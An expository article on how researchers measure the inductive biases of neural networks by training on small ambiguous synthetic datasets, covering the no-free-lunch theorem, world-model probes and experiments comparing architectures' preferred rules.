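# Measuring the inductive biases of neural networks with small synthetic datasets

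## What an inductive bias is and how small datasets expose it

The inductive bias of a learner is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. To measure it in a neural network, researchers train the network on a small artificial dataset that many functions fit, then look at its predictions on inputs that the dataset left out. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, introduce the idea with a quiz question: if f(3) is 6, what is f(4)? Three answers come to mind quickly:

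- 6, if f(x) = 6 whatever x is
- 7, if f(x) = x + 3
- 8, if f(x) = 2x

Any other prediction at x = 4 would also fit the pair (3, 6). For any z, the function f(x) = 6 + (z − 6)(x − 3) equals 6 at 3 and z at 4, so 100 fits the data as well as 8 does. Most people would find 100 a perverse answer, and that reaction is an inductive bias too. Suppose two learners receive only this pair, and one predicts 7 at x = 4 while the other predicts 8. Both had the same data, so the difference must come from the learners.

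A single answer is weak evidence, though. The function f(x) = x² − 5x + 12 also gives 6 at 3 and 8 at 4, and it doesn't differ from doubling until 5, where it gives 12 instead of 10. Experimenters therefore check several new inputs. They also repeat the training with different random seeds, because a tendency shows up only over repeated runs. A seed fixes the network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. Kharitonov and Chaabouni did both with small networks and found that different architectures learned sharply different rules.

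### Learners and the functions they return

A *learner* is a procedure that takes a dataset of input-output pairs and returns a function from inputs to outputs, called the *learned function*. A *held-out input* is one that the dataset does not contain. The learner returns one learned function for each dataset it receives. The inductive bias is a property of the learner, and the learned functions are the evidence for it.

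For a neural network that starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), the learner is the architecture plus the training procedure. This is more complicated for modern language models, which learn in stages. *Pretraining* sets the weights using a large dataset, usually by training the network to predict the next token in a sequence, where a token may be a word, a piece of a word or a move in a game. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *In-context learning* doesn't change the weights. Instead, the user puts examples in the model's input, and the model's output on a new case depends on them.

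A pretrained network with frozen weights and a fixed prompt is a single function, so by itself it does not meet the definition of a learner. The network combined with a fine-tuning recipe (an optimiser, a learning rate and a number of steps) does meet it, because the combination takes a dataset and returns a function. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a foundation model (a large pretrained model that people adapt to many tasks) as a learning algorithm in this sense, and the definition also covers in-context learning. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had earlier written in *Learning Which Features Matter* that "a pretrained neural network plays the role of the learner".

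In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the instances. Gordon and Desjardins quote this definition in their survey of how learning systems select their biases, then widen it to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for measurement, since all the functions being compared fit the training data and the question is what else distinguishes them.

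A bias can be absolute, so that a learner cannot return certain functions at all, or a matter of degree, so that it can return nearly any function but favours some over others. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, can represent any function but favours those that depend mostly on neighbouring parts of the sequence. A proof that an architecture can compute some rule therefore doesn't establish whether it will ever learn that rule in training.

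### Where the bias comes from

A network's inductive bias comes most obviously from its architecture. *Identity Crisis* (2019) trained networks on a single example of the identity function, whose output equals its input. Some architectures generalised and others memorised, and the paper describes the differences between them as vast. Two networks with the same architecture and number of parameters can also differ in bias if one is deeper and the other wider. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) fine-tuned variants of T5, a pretrained text-to-text model, on sentences that fit both a grammatical rule and a rule about word position. They then regressed accuracy under the grammatical rule on the number of parameters. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers and 0.13 when they came from wider embeddings.

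Pretraining data also shift the bias, sometimes a long way. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every positive example had its main verb in the "-ing" form and had "the" before "a". Networks with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule well when only that rule fitted the labels, but they followed the superficial one when both did. Only the public model followed the grammatical rule with some regularity on the ambiguous data. Networks needed far more pretraining data to tend to generalise by a grammatical feature than to be able to represent it.

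The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen found that pretraining on child-directed speech produced a preference for grammatical structure with roughly a tenth of the data that web text or Wikipedia required. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) uses pretraining as a stand-in for an inductive bias that the experimenter chooses. Its experiments pretrain a GPT-2-sized network on an artificial language with a single structural principle, before any exposure to human language, and then fine-tune it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque.

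The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, is easier to overlook. When many settings of the weights fit the data, different optimisers can reach different ones. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. From the same starting weights, the optimiser Shampoo produced more compact internal representations than SGD or AdamW did, and the network forgot less of the earlier versions. This experiment concerns forgetting more than extrapolation, and Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) is closer to the f(3) puzzle. In financial time series, where the signal is weak, the optimiser determined which of several near-optimal functions training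 reached, even when their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Pascanu and colleagues also note that the architecture of a large pretrained model is hard to change, but anyone who fine-tunes the model can change the optimiser.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning can also lead the same model to generalise differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always before the description, and tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could go from description to name. Its accuracy was near zero after plain fine-tuning and near the ceiling with the whole dataset in context. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different ranking when they taught 18 open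 models artificial grammars. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two modes tied on other languages. They also compared the biases of the two modes by correlating the probabilities a model gave to strings under each. The biases were similar while the model had only partly learned the language, and they diverged as it improved. Which mode generalises better seems to depend on the task, but because the modes differ, a bias measured in one does not carry over to the other.

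A network's bias can also depend on chance. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found large differences in bias between networks that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same accuracy.

A measured bias is thus a property of the whole combination of architecture, pretraining data, optimiser and training recipe, and a single measurement cannot show how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of one, an experimenter has to vary it and hold the others fixed. Vafa and colleagues do this for pretraining by comparing each pretrained network with one of the same architecture that starts from random weights.

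### World models, states and consistent datasets

The f(3) puzzle compares a few particular functions. Often the interesting hypothesis is the less specific one that a network has learned some structure behind its data and will use it on any new task. A *postulated world model* makes this hypothesis precise. It consists of a set of *states* Φ and a mapping φ that assigns each input x to one state φ(x), in the notation of Vafa and colleagues. The investigator proposes both, and the network's behaviour may have nothing to do with them.

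One of their test cases is a walker on a line. Say the line has five positions and the walker starts at position 1. An input is a sequence of moves: R for a step right, L for a step left, and S for staying put. Moves off either end are illegal. The state is the walker's final position, so RRL, RSS and SSR are different inputs with the same state, position 2.

A dataset is *consistent* with the world model if its outputs depend on the inputs only through their states. In symbols, there is a function g from states to outputs such that y = g(φ(x)) for every pair (x, y) in the dataset. For the walker, we can make a consistent dataset by tossing a coin to label each position 0 or 1, then giving each sequence the label of the position where it ends.

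This restriction is severe. Of the 13 legal sequences of three moves, four end at position 1, five at position 2, three at position 3 and one at position 4. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to assign binary labels to these sequences, but only 2⁴ = 16 of them give the same label to all sequences that end at the same position.

A consistent dataset might contain just two examples, RRL → 1 and SSS → 0, with SSR held out. As in the f(3) puzzle, several rules fit the examples but disagree on other inputs. A learner that generalises by position will predict 1 for SSR, because SSR ends where RRL does. The rules "output 1 if the sequence contains an L" and "output 1 if the first move is R" also fit both examples, but they predict 0. The rule "output 1 if there is an R anywhere" agrees with position on SSR, so telling the two apart requires a sequence such as RLS, which contains an R but ends back at position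 1, as SSS does.

The two examples give no information about position 3, so a learner that generalises by position may predict either 0 or 1 there. But it should make the same prediction for RRS, RSR and SRR, since all three end at position 3. The test therefore checks whether the predictions agree, because accuracy on those three sequences has no meaning. A learner that outputs 1 for everything would also pass, so Vafa and colleagues use two scores. R-IB measures whether a learner treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it tells different states apart. They also average over many consistent datasets, since two positions may share a label by chance in any one of them.

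### Three ways to measure

The most direct method is to write down two or more candidate rules that agree on the training data but disagree on held-out inputs, such as "add three" and "double", and check which one the learned functions follow. The results are easy to interpret, but if a learner follows a rule outside the list, the investigator finds out only that it matches none of the candidates.

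To test for a postulated state structure, the investigator needs to specify only the states, not how outputs depend on them, so any of the 16 position-respecting labellings above would count as a success. This suits questions about world models, where researchers hope that one structure will serve many tasks.

Both methods can only confirm or reject a bias that someone has already proposed. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work and call for methods that automatically construct the implicit world model from a model's behaviour. Searching for the bias without first naming a rule is the least settled of the three approaches.

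### Where the approach came from

The reasoning began in linguistics, with Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus in the 1960s. An English-speaking child learns to turn statements into yes/no questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In short sentences, "move the first auxiliary" and "move the auxiliary of the main clause" give the same result. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The man who did read the book will leave", but such sentences are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up 0.22% of its corpus, and an earlier count put them below 0.1% of speech to children. Children still learn the main-clause rule, typically before they are six. Chomsky concluded that they must have inborn biases specific to language.

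That conclusion remains in dispute. Yang and colleagues trained networks without built-in grammar on as few as 10 million words and found above-chance generalisation on such constructions, though the networks learned less efficiently than children do. Experiments on networks rely only on the weaker step in the argument, that if the data leave a choice open and a learner consistently chooses one option, the preference comes from the learner. Researchers still build training sets on this principle. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), for instance, puts evidence for a grammatical rule into a model's first language and tests whether it affects generalisation in a second.

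A second line of work came from developmental psychology. Children tend to extend a new object name to things of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. Ritter and colleagues tested deep networks for this bias. They showed an image classifier a novel object, one item that matched it in shape and another that matched it in colour, using photographs of stimuli from the psychologists' experiments. The classifier paired the object with the shape match 68% of the time. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) then showed how little data such a bias requires. After learning four object categories from three examples each, a small network chose the shape match for entirely new objects 80% of the time, up from about a third before training. Networks that learned colour-based categories acquired a colour bias instead.

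Later studies used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another to argue that image networks rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the supposed texture cue in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which shape information drives the "texture" cue. If a held-out input does not cleanly separate the rival rules, a network's answer to it is little evidence of bias, and testing more networks does not fix this.

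The *inductive bias probe*, which Vafa and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, applies the same logic to world models. It fits a model to many datasets consistent with the postulated states, a hundred in the main experiments, and checks whether the learned functions follow those states. They motivate the probe with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target function.

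## What the no-free-lunch theorem supports

David Wolpert published the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. For binary labels, it implies that every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible labelings, is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to succeed. Justifying a way to measure that bias, as Vafa and colleagues do, takes more argument than the theorem provides.

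### A proof by counting

For finitely many inputs, the version of the theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) can be proved by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. The data fix m of a target function's n outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each possible value is taken by kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions, so any prediction there is right for exactly one in k of them. This holds for every unseen input and every dataset, so a learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all target functions, is also 1/k.

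Each of the eight 3-bit inputs, 000 to 111, has a binary label. A learner sees the labels of 000, 001, 010, 100 and 110 and must predict the labels of 011, 101 and 111. Those three inputs have eight possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under three labellings and none right under one. Averaged over the eight labellings, it gets (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 out of 3 right.

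The argument covers any learner whose predictions depend only on the training data, even one that fits those data badly. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in all 256 functions does no better, because after seeing five labels they still assign probability one half to 011 having label 1.

### When the targets follow states

Now suppose the label depends only on the first two bits. The eight inputs then fall into four states of two inputs each.

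| State | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | none |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |

A target now needs only one label per state, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 of the 2⁸ = 256 functions. A learner given the states can copy each missing label from the other input in the same state, so it gets all three right for all 16 targets. If both inputs of some state were missing, it would have to guess that state's label and would do a little worse. Averaged over all 56 ways to choose the five seen inputs, it gets about 2.57 out of 3 right.

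The theorem still applies to this learner, so its average score over all 256 targets must be 1.5. It scores 3 on the 16 targets that respect the states, so it averages only 1.4 on the other 240. Grouping inputs by the wrong states doesn't help. A learner that groups them by their last two bits averages 1.5 when the targets depend only on the first two.

Narrowing 256 functions to 16 takes four bits of information. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* develops an information-theoretic measure of how much inductive bias real tasks require.

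### From the theorem to the inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues argue roughly as follows. If any function could have generated the data, no learner beats another on average. A learner with limited data must still extrapolate, so it does better when the true function is among those it tends to return. Those functions represent its inductive bias. A world model permits only functions that respect its states. A foundation model that has learned the world model should therefore be biased towards these functions, and the inductive bias probe tests whether it is.

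The claim that a learner does better on the functions it tends to return is close to true by definition, and it doesn't depend on averaging over all targets. The one exception is a learner that tosses a fair coin for each unseen input. It scores 1.5 out of 3 on average whatever the target is, so it favours no function. Its R-IB and D-IB on held-out inputs would both be 0.5, which makes it a useful example of a learner with no bias.

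The step from a bias to a state structure is weaker. Consider a learner biased towards functions whose label depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. There are eight ways to choose the bits (including none of them) and two ways to assign the labels, so this learner also favours 16 functions. If the target is one of them, the five seen labels determine which one, and the learner gets all three missing labels right. Its bias is as strong as that of the learner that uses the states, and it does just as well on its own targets. But grouping inputs into states doesn't describe this bias. Any two inputs differ in some bit, and one of the 16 functions outputs that bit, so it gives the two inputs different labels. If all 16 functions must give the same label to every input in a state, each state can contain only one input.

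State structures are a tiny minority of the possible restrictions. Eight inputs can be grouped into states in 4,140 ways, while a learner could favour any of 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, sets of functions. The theorem gives no reason to expect a network's bias to be one of the 4,140, so that expectation needs another basis, such as knowing that a board position determines the legal moves in a game.

The "should" in the argument also rests on the assumption that a model that has learned the states will treat the new task as depending on them. A small dataset cannot guarantee this. In the example above, eight functions fit the five labels, and only one of them respects the states. Returning one of the other seven is not a logical mistake. A learner that does so may have represented the states perfectly well but favored functions that depend on something else.

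### What a hundred datasets can establish

The theorem also leaves open whether a modest number of small tasks is enough to identify a bias. Predicting how a learner will behave on new datasets from its behaviour on others is itself an induction problem. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for learning to learn. After a learner has seen the complete target functions of some problems, every possible function remains equally common as the target of the next one. The same counting applies to an investigator trying to predict a learner's responses. In the 3-bit example there are 1,792 different datasets with five labelled inputs, and a learner could respond to each in eight ways. If every learner were equally plausible, knowing its responses to 100 of these datasets would not help predict its response to the next.

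Random sampling avoids this problem for averages. Suppose the investigator draws datasets independently from a fixed distribution and scores the learner from 0 to 1 on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of 100 scores lies within 0.14 of the true mean with at least 95% probability, for any learner. With 400 datasets the margin is 0.07. A few hundred tasks can therefore estimate R-IB or D-IB reasonably well for the kind of dataset the investigator samples.

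An R-IB estimate doesn't identify the bias behind it. A value of 0.75 could come from a learner that handles half of the states perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, or from one that is moderately reliable on all of them. The estimate also doesn't carry over to larger datasets, or to labels that depend on the states in a different way, because the sampling guarantee covers only the distribution the datasets came from.

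### Does the method need the theorem?

The inductive bias probe mostly relies on the fact that finite data don't determine the outputs for unseen inputs. This is weaker than the no-free-lunch theorem and is only the first half of its counting proof. A learner that keeps choosing the same kind of function has a preference, regardless of how often each function is the target in the real world. The theorem is about accuracy, whereas R-IB and D-IB only compare a learner's predictions with each other.

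*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the no-free-lunch theorem needs an unrestricted family of functions, so the theorem no longer applies once we assume something like smoothness or sparsity. The paper's own result needs only two smooth candidate functions that nearly agree on the range of inputs in the training data, and only data from outside that range can settle which is right. Suppose the root-mean-square gap between the candidates on that range is ε, and a learner has n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then no test can identify the true candidate with probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) both when the first candidate is true and when the second is, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations and a gap one hundredth the size of the noise, the limit is 52%.

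The paper's first example compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. They differ by about 0.007 at x = π and by about 800 at 3π. Aguilar and colleagues trained a small network on noise-free sine data between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. With x as its input, the network had a relative error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. When the same architecture received sin x and cos x as inputs, both errors were 0.3%. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the curve as a sine wave even when its input data came from the polynomial. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Comparing just these two functions is enough to show a bias in a pretrained model, without averaging over all functions.

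The theorem gives a reason to care about inductive bias because it rules out a learner good enough to do without one. A bias towards some set of states improves accuracy on tasks that respect those states and reduces it on others, as the scores of 3 and 1.4 in the example illustrate. How much a low score matters therefore depends on the tasks the model will be used for.

### Real problems are not a uniform sample

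Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that the theorem averages over labellings very unlike those in the real world. They object to the common use of the theorem as a reason to design a special learner for each problem. Their argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Nearly all strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For a string of bits picked uniformly at random, the chance that some program at least ten bits shorter prints it is at most 1 in 512. A uniform average over labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, on which no learner can do well.

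Real labels can often be compressed. A trained classifier can compress them because labels to which it gives high probability need few bits to encode. Those bits plus the size of the classifier give an upper limit on the complexity of the labels given the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues found totals well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets. They also rearranged tables of data, on topics such as airline delays, into small images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised well even though they are suited to pictures, where neighbouring pixels are related, and the tables had no such structure.

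They then tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. They built integer sequences from short arithmetic expressions, so that (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured complexity by the length of the expression. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights were far more likely to produce simple repeating strings than complicated ones. They conclude that inductive biases deserve discussion but that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in it.

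It is unclear how general this preference is. *Neural Redshift* (2024), which also examines networks with random weights, reports that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias and that the bias depends on components such as ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero), residual connections and layer normalisation. Experimenters therefore have to measure this bias too for the network they are using.

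If Goldblum and colleagues are right about real data, the theorem is a poor guide to practice, but the case for measuring biases hardly changes, because simple functions can fit the same data and still differ on new inputs. In the f(3) puzzle, the constant 6, "add three" and "double" are all short rules that fit, and a general preference for simplicity doesn't determine which one a network learns. It also doesn't ensure that a given state structure will be simple for a network.

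Learning theory shows that some learning algorithms are better than others, but the no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply that all of them equally lack justification. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) address this conflict from the philosophy of induction. They argue that the theorems assume an algorithm is purely data-driven, so its bias must be built in. Many standard algorithms take a model as well as data each time they are used, and the model represents the bias. Such an algorithm can be good relative to the model it receives. The oracle that Vafa and colleagues use for comparison is a clear example, because it receives the true states along with the dataset. A pretrained network is harder to classify, because its bias is already in the weights and nobody has written it down. An investigator therefore has to infer the bias from the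 network's behaviour.

Some versions of the theorem don't depend on a uniform average. Gordon Belot's *Absolutely no free lunches!* (2020) considers learners that predict an endless binary sequence bit by bit. A learner that must predict each bit as 0 or 1, rather than give a probability, can eventually stop making mistakes on only countably many sequences, because the bits up to its last mistake determine all the later ones. There are uncountably many sequences, so every such learner keeps making mistakes on most of them.

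### Simplicity relative to what?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have low complexity, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". They illustrate the problem with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits as well and gives f(0) = 9. A common recommendation is to choose from a small class of functions, such as the 361 straight lines. But the second function also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, so size alone does not favour the lines.

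Ebtekar and colleagues use their theorem about learning to learn to argue that the past success of simple rules doesn't by itself justify relying on them in future, since past problems constrain future ones only if we already assume some connection between them. They apply the same argument to evolution, using a population of creatures that each compute some function, where only those that give the right answer survive each day. If the initial population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so selection needs an uneven starting population in the same way that a learner needs a bias.

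Ebtekar and colleagues base their own proposal on *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. The mixture's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. For a 20-bit program with weight 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also let the programs use all the information that the learner already has, so "short" means short given that information. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data. This guarantees that no predictor within the learner's reach would have been much more accurate, at least under logarithmic loss, though the learner's predictions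 may still be inaccurate.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already shown that a free lunch exists under a prior that favours low Kolmogorov complexity, though its algorithms are computable only in the limit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that results like these provide a universal learner. No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, because one can always compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then never settles on the right answer. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is incomputable. Sterkenburg also questions whether a preference for simplicity matters in the theory. The method is reliable because its mixture gives every candidate some positive weight, and many other weightings do the same.

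The choice of programming language also causes difficulty, especially for small datasets. The length of the shortest program differs between any two universal languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the whole dataset. Predicting 100 binary labels by tossing coins gives a loss of 100 bits. If the right rule takes 200 bits to write in the chosen language, the bound permits losses worse than coin tossing. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by letting programs use existing languages and data, which shortens the descriptions of anything people already know. Even so, the theory does not determine exactly what a network should predict from a hundred examples.

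Researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction, and some of these networks generalise well to new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation, because by the no-free-lunch argument no training data determine behaviour on unseen inputs. Part of the bias must come from the architecture or the training procedure. They call for research into how much bias successful networks have before receiving any data.

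### Can one bias serve many tasks?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single flexible learner biased toward simplicity can handle a wide range of problems. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, test this by changing the architecture. A transformer consists largely of linear operations with a few fixed non-linear functions between them, mainly the GeLU in its feed-forward layers and the softmax in its attention layers. The researchers replaced these functions with adjustable piecewise-linear ones.

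In the first stage, the experimenters tuned the curves to one task while training several networks in parallel, which had different seeds but shared the curves. They fitted the network weights to one part of the training data and the curves to another, typically 20%, so that the curves would not just suit one set of weights. In the second stage, the experimenters froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one. If curves tuned to one task help on another, the two tasks benefit from similar biases.

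Teney and colleagues used eight algorithmic tasks:

- memorising a table
- checking whether parentheses balance
- adding modulo 97
- finding an item in a list
- adding four-digit numbers
- adding the same numbers with their digits reversed
- copying a sequence
- evaluating nested arithmetic modulo 7

Tuned networks learned the tasks they were tuned for faster, and their results varied less between seeds. On ordinary addition and nested arithmetic, they converged two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. These gains rarely carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones, such as the two forms of four-digit addition. Many tuned networks did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

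By contrast, the gains were small when the experimenters tuned networks to seven datasets of English and computer code. On a collection of children's stories, a two-layer network's accuracy at predicting the next token rose from 63.7% to 64.3%. On a large web dataset, they tuned the curve with a two-layer network and reused it in deeper ones. The validation loss of a twelve-layer network fell from 3.72 to 3.68. Networks tuned to one text dataset did about as well on the others, so the biases that suit English and code seem largely compatible.

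Teney and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict them. It rules out a learner that beats chance on average over all functions. Eight tasks are a tiny fraction of all functions, so one learner could be the best on all eight if it did worse elsewhere. The poor transfer is therefore a finding about these tasks and this way of tuning. Teney and colleagues leave open whether the loss of generality is inevitable, and suggest tuning one architecture to several tasks at once.

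Their comparison between algorithmic tasks also measures something slightly different from inductive bias as defined here. They recorded accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, from 150 for memorising to 3,000 for nested arithmetic, because both kinds of network eventually reached perfect scores on several tasks. A difference in accuracy at that point may reflect how quickly a network fits the data, as well as which function it tends to learn among those that fit.

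The copying task separates the two better. The weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, the curves were tuned on lengths up to 15, and the network was tested on lengths from 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths it hadn't trained on. A version with position encodings designed for longer inputs did better, and tuning its curves improved it further, though it still didn't solve the task. Since the training sequences don't determine how the network behaves at greater lengths, the improvement reflects a change in how it extrapolates.

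## Comparing named rules on ambiguous training data

To compare named rules, an experimenter builds a training set on which they all give the same outputs. The experimenter trains the network on this set from many random seeds and checks that it has learned the examples, then tests it on inputs where the rules disagree to see which rule, if any, it follows.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni designed four such tasks for networks that read one string of symbols and write another.

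| Task | Training data | A held-out input | Output under each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | 10 a's → 10 b's | 12 a's | Count: 12 b's. Memorise: 10 b's |
| Add or multiply | 10 a's → 20 b's | 12 a's | Add ten: 22 b's. Double: 24 b's. Memorise: 20 b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa → b, and three similar strings | aabaa | Hierarchical (middle symbol): b. Linear (fifth symbol): a |
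| Compose or memorise | 40 words with translations, some also preceded by "thrice" | "thrice" before one of the other words | Compose: the translation three times. Memorise: the translation once |

The first two tasks each have a single training example, and the researchers tried several lengths for it. The third has four examples, each with four copies of one symbol on each side of a central symbol. In the fourth, 6, 24 or 36 of the 40 words also appear with "thrice" during training.

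The study compared four kinds of network, with 100 random seeds for each. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory that changes at each symbol. One of these also had attention, which gives the network access to every part of the input while it produces its output. The other two were a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring symbols, and a transformer. All were small and started from random weights.

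### Two ways to score a rule

The first score is the *fraction of perfect agreement*, the share of seeds whose learned function matches a rule on every held-out input. It is easy to interpret but strict, because a seed that disagrees with the rule on even one held-out input is not counted.

*Description length* also takes account of the probabilities that the network gives to outputs it doesn't choose. Imagine a sender who transmits the outputs of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. Both have identical copies of the learner, and both update their copy after each output. If the current copy gives an output probability p, sending it costs −log p nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The total for k outputs is

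L = c − Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ), summed over t = 2, …, k,

where p comes from the learner fitted to the first t − 1 examples, and c is the cost of the first output, which the sender encodes without the learner's help. Kharitonov and Chaabouni send the training outputs first, as one block, and then the held-out outputs that a candidate rule would give. They subtract c from their results because it is the same for every rule. A shorter description length for one rule than for another indicates a bias towards the first.

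Suppose a network has learned that six a's map to six b's, and the held-out inputs are four a's and eight a's. Given four a's, it assigns these probabilities:

- four b's, the counting answer: 0.4
- five b's, which matches neither rule: 0.5
- six b's, the memorising answer: 0.1

The network outputs five b's. If every seed does the same, the fraction of perfect agreement is zero for both rules.

To find the description length of counting, we start with −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats for the first answer, add that answer to the training set and retrain. If the network then gives probability 0.8 to eight b's for eight a's, the second answer adds 0.22 nats, for a total of 1.14. For memorising, we go back to the original training set and start with −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats for six b's. If the network, after retraining on that answer, gives probability 0.3 to six b's for eight a's, the second answer adds 1.20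 nats, for a total of 3.51. The description length of counting is 2.37 nats shorter, which means that the network gave the two counting answers a joint probability about 11 times as high (0.32 against 0.03), a preference that measuring perfect agreement does not detect.

Description length depends on the learner, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but here the experimenter wants to measure that dependence.

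If the sender transmits all the held-out outputs in one block, the description length depends only on how the trained network extrapolates. But if the sender transmits them one by one, the description length also depends on how quickly the network learns the rule from the first few outputs. It can therefore be low even if the network doesn't follow the rule until it has seen an example or two.

### What the small networks preferred

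The results for the LSTM without attention on the counting task show how much the length of one example can matter.

| Length of the training example | Seeds that count | Seeds that memorise | Nats for counting | Nats for memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 97.51 |
| 30 | 97% | 0% | 0.01 | 72.67 |
| 20 | 7% | 0% | 2.49 | 55.67 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 88.27 | 48.67 |

At length 40, every seed inferred the counting rule from one example. At length 20, only 7% of seeds counted perfectly, yet description length was still much lower for counting than for memorising. At length 10, it was lower for memorising, but 48.67 nats is also high, so neither rule describes the network well. By contrast, at least 90% of CNN and transformer seeds memorised at every length.

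The add-or-multiply task is a string version of the f(3) puzzle. CNNs and transformers again memorised, this time in every seed. The rule that the LSTM without attention learned depended on the number of a's in the training example. It added in 95% of seeds when the example had ten a's and doubled in 94% when it had twenty.

The architectures differed in another way on nested strings. The transformer followed the hierarchical rule in 69% of seeds and never the linear one, while the CNN followed the linear rule in all seeds. The LSTM without attention followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in only 5% of seeds, but its description length was 31.04 nats for that rule and 61.84 for the linear one. The shorter description length again indicates a preference that is barely visible in the percentage of seeds.

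On the "thrice" task, the CNN's preference for composing or memorising depended on the number of compositional examples. With 36, it composed perfectly in three quarters of seeds. With six, it did so in none, and memorising had a much shorter description length than composing (29.66 nats against 131.63). The transformer favoured memorising even with 36 examples (6.36 nats against 147.83).

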